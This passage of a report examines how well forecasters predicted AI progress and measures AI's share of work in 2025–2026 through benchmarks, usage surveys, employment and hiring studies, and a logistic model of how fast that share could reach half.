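Many of the predictions come from a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the general public, whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys monthly (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The table sets some of the forecasts that Todd scored beside the actual outcomes.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
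| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
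| Effects on GDP and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Grace and colleagues' respondents had expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In another AI Impacts survey, of over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median forecast was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems, with a computer-checked proof.

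Forecasters haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews the 32 milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey and judges the experts' overall view of progress "just right". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, but the forecast for a cybersecurity test was off by 20 points.

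Progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, the boldest scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable trends had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to 75%. But the scenario's forecast of $38 billion in annual revenue for the largest AI company by September 2026 was too low, as Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then.

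Forecasts of employment have so far been more accurate than forecasts of capability. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment by now, and Federal Reserve staff still find small and mixed effects on the labour market (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). This is weak evidence that the economists' long-run forecasts are right, because someone who expects mass unemployment in 2035 could also have predicted little change within two years.

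The forecast for work done with AI's help is a more useful test of deployment. The outcome was 1.7 percentage points higher than predicted, a relative difference of over 40%. If deployment keeps exceeding expectations, forecasts that assume a long lag before AI affects employment will start to look too slow as well.

### The past as a base rate

None of these forecasters uses the speed at which workers left farming to estimate how quickly AI will take over work. The AI Futures Project relies on trends in AI, mostly from the past few years. The AI Impacts surveys collect judgements that researchers can reach however they like.

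Economists use history more, but mainly as a reason to expect moderate change. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study cite historical base rates (how often or how fast something has happened in similar past cases), slow adoption, and the effects of earlier general-purpose technologies on growth. Their cases are mostly from modern economic growth. Even the rapid scenario's results have precedents, such as economic growth after the Second World War and labour-force participation before large numbers of women took paid jobs.

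The AI literature mostly uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions to measure the size of a transformation. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* compares past technologies by their effects on world output and on the capacity to make war, and treats only these two revolutions as changes on the largest scale. The comparison helps show how large a transformation AI would have to cause to rank with them, but it doesn't estimate when that will happen or how long it will take.

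The decline of farming can at least show how unusual a forecast is. Cognitive occupations now employ 62.4% of American workers. If AI did half of these jobs within ten years, and the jobs disappeared without similar ones replacing them, roughly 31% of American workers would have to leave cognitive occupations, or about three percentage points a year. Farming's share of employment fell by about 0.6 points a year in the United States between 1880 and 1920, and by one point a year in China between 1988 and 2008.

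A decline three times as fast as China's is possible, since firms can adopt software much faster than a country can build factories and cities. But no country on record has moved workers out of farming nearly that fast, so a forecaster who predicts such a decline needs evidence about how quickly employers are replacing people with AI.

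## Measurements of AI's share of work in 2025 and 2026

AI now matches or beats professionals on more than half of the tasks in a leading test of office work. It does a much smaller share of the work in the economy, and so far has had little visible effect on how many people have jobs. AI's progress toward the five half marks therefore varies widely, and nobody has good measurements for some of them.

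### Tests of paid work

GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in September 2025, comes closest to measuring Karnofsky's capability threshold. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. The tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2026). According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field compares an AI model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

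When GDPval came out, the best model won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. By December 2025, about three months later, the rate had passed 50% and reached 70.9%, according to *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025).

Even a perfect score would cover less than a third of US pay, which is still a long way from half of all work. *GDPval* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, puts the combined earnings of the 44 occupations at $3 trillion a year, while Americans earn more than $10 trillion a year in wages.

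Some newer results compare AI models with each other instead of with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* does this using Elo ratings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, nine more than the runner-up, so it should win about 51% of direct comparisons between the two. These ratings don't measure what share of professional work either model can do.

AI does far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built from real freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200, according to Scale AI. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

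At first, the best AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step work by itself) succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About eight months later, Anthropic's model Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Stronger models have come out since, so the current figure is probably higher. The Center capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project, so the projects it succeeded on probably cost no more than hiring a freelancer.

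AI scores lower on this index partly because language models are good at writing documents, whereas many freelance projects need 3D models, technical drawings or video. For one bathroom redesign, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. An AI judge that the Center built and tuned on older models missed many such failures. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%.

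On software tests, AI usually fails more often at tasks that take people longer, but the Center found no such pattern in the freelance projects. Current models can produce some digital art that would take a person hours in just minutes, but they cannot reliably transcribe music.

A high score on either test would not mean that AI could replace the people who do this work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Employees often have to work out what the task is, and may need to ask colleagues before starting.

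### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without human help, the research tasks that its researchers assign them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

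These figures describe the tasks that researchers chose to give agents. Researchers may hold back tasks they expect agents to fail, which would raise the success rate, or assign harder tasks as agents improve, which would lower it. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's previous report, from September, excluded uncertain outcomes from its success charts. In that report, people had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

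Cost is another complication. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000. At $2,400 a day, the total over 250 working days is $600,000. The agents may be worth that to OpenAI, but applying a threshold that requires AI to cost about as much as a person would mean comparing their costs task by task.

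After testing public models for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in November that capability is also becoming harder to track (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### How much work AI does

Nobody has directly counted the hours a person would need to do the work AI does. Anthropic's Economic Index samples conversations with Claude and matches them to the tasks of different occupations, which shows what people use this one AI system for.

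The index shows that people are giving whole tasks to AI. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) compared ordinary chat with Claude Code, which lets the AI work by itself for long periods. When the output was a blog post or article, the median chat had 13 rounds of discussion and the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, 77% of use showed signs of automation in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025).

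But the index cannot show AI's share of all work, because it leaves out work done without Claude. If use of Claude doubled in every occupation, the percentages in the index would stay the same.

Anthropic has also estimated that people already use AI for about a third of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, according to City AM's *Anthropic: AI hasn’t caused job losses yet, but hiring is slowing*. This is a count of tasks, and AI may account for only a small part of the hours spent on each one.

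The June report also includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. The respondents were far from typical workers, since about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women.

Surveys of the wider workforce give lower figures. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2025) found that Americans used generative AI for 4.1% of their working hours in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. This measure works less well as AI improves, because it counts only the time people spend using AI. An agent that works alone all afternoon adds just the few minutes someone spent giving it instructions.

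Estimates also depend on whether surveys count workers or firms. Anthropic (2025) reports that about 40% of US employees said in 2025 that they used AI at work, twice as many as in 2023. In August 2025, however, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey found that 9.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services. Most firms are small, and employees may use a chatbot for email without their employer counting it as part of production.

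AI has spread much faster than electricity did. About 53% of people were using generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Electricity reached American farm households more than 30 years after it reached cities. But these adoption figures count even minimal use, such as a household with one light bulb or a person who asks a chatbot for recipes.

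AI use is already much heavier at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, AI would be doing 86% of the company's work. But an agent may do a day's worth of a person's work in an hour, or produce nothing useful, so AI's share could be much higher or lower.

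### Jobs and hiring

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The monthly payroll estimate has a margin of error of more than 100,000, so employment may have risen. If about 60% of adults still have jobs, as in 2025, roughly one worker in six would have to stop working before that share fell to 50%.

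Companies have blamed AI for few of their layoffs so far. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That total is about 0.12% of the US labour force of about 170 million people. American employers lay off around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month.

The true number could be lower, because some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or higher, because others may replace people without mentioning it. The pace seems to have picked up. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of over 100,000 such job cuts in the first half of 2026 alone, though the two counts may follow different rules.

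Layoff counts also miss reduced hiring, which provides the best evidence of an effect. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow millions of workers month by month. They compared occupations highly exposed to AI with others in the same firms, so that a bad year for one firm would not distort the results. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed after late 2022. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations.

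This design controls for shocks that affect a whole firm equally, but not for others that might hurt young programmers more than young nurses, such as the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 or technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the result when they left out technology firms and computing jobs, which makes these explanations less likely. ADP's customers are also not a random sample of employers.

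In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini and Lichtinger used online CVs and job advertisements from about 285,000 US firms. After adopting generative AI, firms employed fewer junior staff than non-adopters, mainly because they hired fewer. However, the firms that chose to adopt AI may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory found no significant rise in unemployment among workers in occupations exposed to AI. But according to the newsletter Decided, people aged 22 to 25 became about 14% less likely to find a job in one of those occupations, though this result was barely statistically significant.

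A hiring slowdown of this size would take a long time to show up in total employment. If one in 45 workers retires each year, hiring 14% fewer replacements shrinks an occupation by 0.3% a year, or about 3% in a decade.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) looked for effects on people in Denmark who already had jobs. It linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Workers said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time on average. Their pay and hours hardly changed, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

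The Danish records are more complete than ADP's, and the surveys show who used AI. The study is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 changed little, but it predates agents that can do hours of work alone.

In more recent interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which suggests that employers still prefer hiring fewer people to dismissing existing staff. The study did not include companies that had never tried AI or had tried it and given up.

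Freelancers have less protection, because a client can stop sending work. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes research by Siddiq and Zhang, who followed 49,610 people on Upwork from 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the fields most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rates became a better one. This suggests that AI can weaken the position of skilled workers well before it eliminates their work.

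### Income and occupations

Labour's share of income is closer to the 50% mark than employment is. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 53.8% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was well above 60% for much of the 20th century, and most of the decline came before generative AI, so AI is probably not the main cause.

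The definition matters a great deal when the share is this close to half. Jones and Tonetti's figure for private business was 58% in 2023, and Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios at about 60%. The measures differ from one another by more than the lowest differs from half.

AI has so far eliminated almost no occupations. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen found that automation had eliminated only one of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, lift operator. If AI eliminates most occupations, it will be a break with the past, but the count of lost occupations will probably be the last of the five measures to show the change.

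### Why employment has barely moved

An agent that succeeds at half of its tasks saves less than half of the labour, because someone has to check its results and redo the failures. If each task takes a person three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, people still spend an average of two hours per task, so the agent saves a third of the labour.

| Agent's success rate | Average human time per task | Labour saved |
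|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.81 hours | 6% |
| 46% | 2.12 hours | 29% |
| 79% | 1.13 hours | 62% |
| 95% | 0.65 hours | 78% |

At a 23% success rate, the agent is hardly worth using. Doubling that rate makes the saving almost five times as large, so early improvements in AI could affect employment very little and later ones much more. Checking the agent's work eventually becomes the main cost. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

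Saving labour also does not remove a job until the firm reorganises. If AI takes over half the tasks of each of ten workers, the firm still has ten half-occupied people. To employ only five, it has to redistribute the remaining tasks, and the person who knows the clients may not be able to take over the accounts. The companies that Anthropic interviewed said the most valuable uses of AI often involved this kind of reorganisation.

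Licensing laws are another obstacle. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on architectural drawings, for instance, but in the United States a licensed architect has to seal the drawings for many buildings. AI could reduce the number of architects a firm needs, but not to zero unless the rules change.

Physical work also limits AI's overall share. Cognitive occupations employ 62.4% of American workers, so if AI did none of the other work, it would have to do about 80% of cognitive work to reach half of the total. Even if AI matched every office worker on a test, the result would be little evidence of whether it could do the work of the remaining 37.6%.

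When work gets cheaper, clients may want more of it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI has an interest in this finding, and the new projects may not go to the people who lost work. Still, the 7% fall in demand that Siddiq and Zhang found is much smaller than we would expect if clients had still wanted the same amount of work and given AI everything it could do.

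Some of these obstacles are likely to last longer than others. Better models reduce the reliability problem, and firms can reorganise within a few years once doing so is profitable. Laws and physical work may hold AI back for longer. A forecaster who expects employment to stay stable because it has been stable so far is assuming that AI will not quickly become reliable and that firms will not quickly reorganise around it.

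### From 5% to 50%

How soon AI does half of all work depends heavily on how quickly its share grows from its current low level. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped, or logistic, curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the end. If AI's share follows this curve, the odds, meaning AI's share of the work divided by people's share, double at regular intervals.

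If AI does 5% of the work, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. At the half mark they are 1 to 1, so they have to grow by a factor of 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. In general,

years to half = d × log₂((1 − s) ÷ s)

where s is AI's share at the start and d is the number of years it takes the odds to double.

| Odds double every | Starting from 2% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
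| Year | 5.6 years | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 2 years | 11.2 years | 8.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 28.1 years | 21.2 years | 15.8 years |

Starting from 5%, AI's share of work reaches half in about four years if the odds double every year, and in about 21 years if they double every five years. The starting share matters less than the doubling time, since starting from 10% would shorten either estimate by only about a quarter.

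Fast and slow curves are hard to tell apart early on. After one year, AI's share would be 9.5% on the fastest curve in the table and 5.7% on the slowest, a difference of less than four percentage points. Survey results can easily differ by more than that when the surveys define AI use differently.

Even the slowest of these curves is much faster than the move out of farming. Between 1880 and 1920, the share of Americans working outside farming rose from 50% to 75%. The odds therefore tripled in 40 years, which means they doubled about every 25 years. At that speed, a share would take 107 years to rise from 5% to 50%. At China's speed between 1988 and 2008, it would take about 73 years.

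Measurements of AI imply much faster growth, but the rates vary. On OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, the odds of success doubled about every five months between March and October 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, they doubled about every three months. The ratio of American working hours in which people used AI to those in which they didn't doubled only about every 18 months. At that rate, people would be using AI in half of working hours in about 2031.

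Forecasters do not yet have an agreed data series for AI's share of work to fit a curve to. The two measures that are growing fastest track what AI can do on selected tasks, and the slowest tracks how people spend their time. Each estimate also rests on only two data points, which cannot show where growth will level off. If regulation and physical work limited AI to 40% of all work, its early growth would look almost the same as if it were heading for 100%, but it would never reach half.
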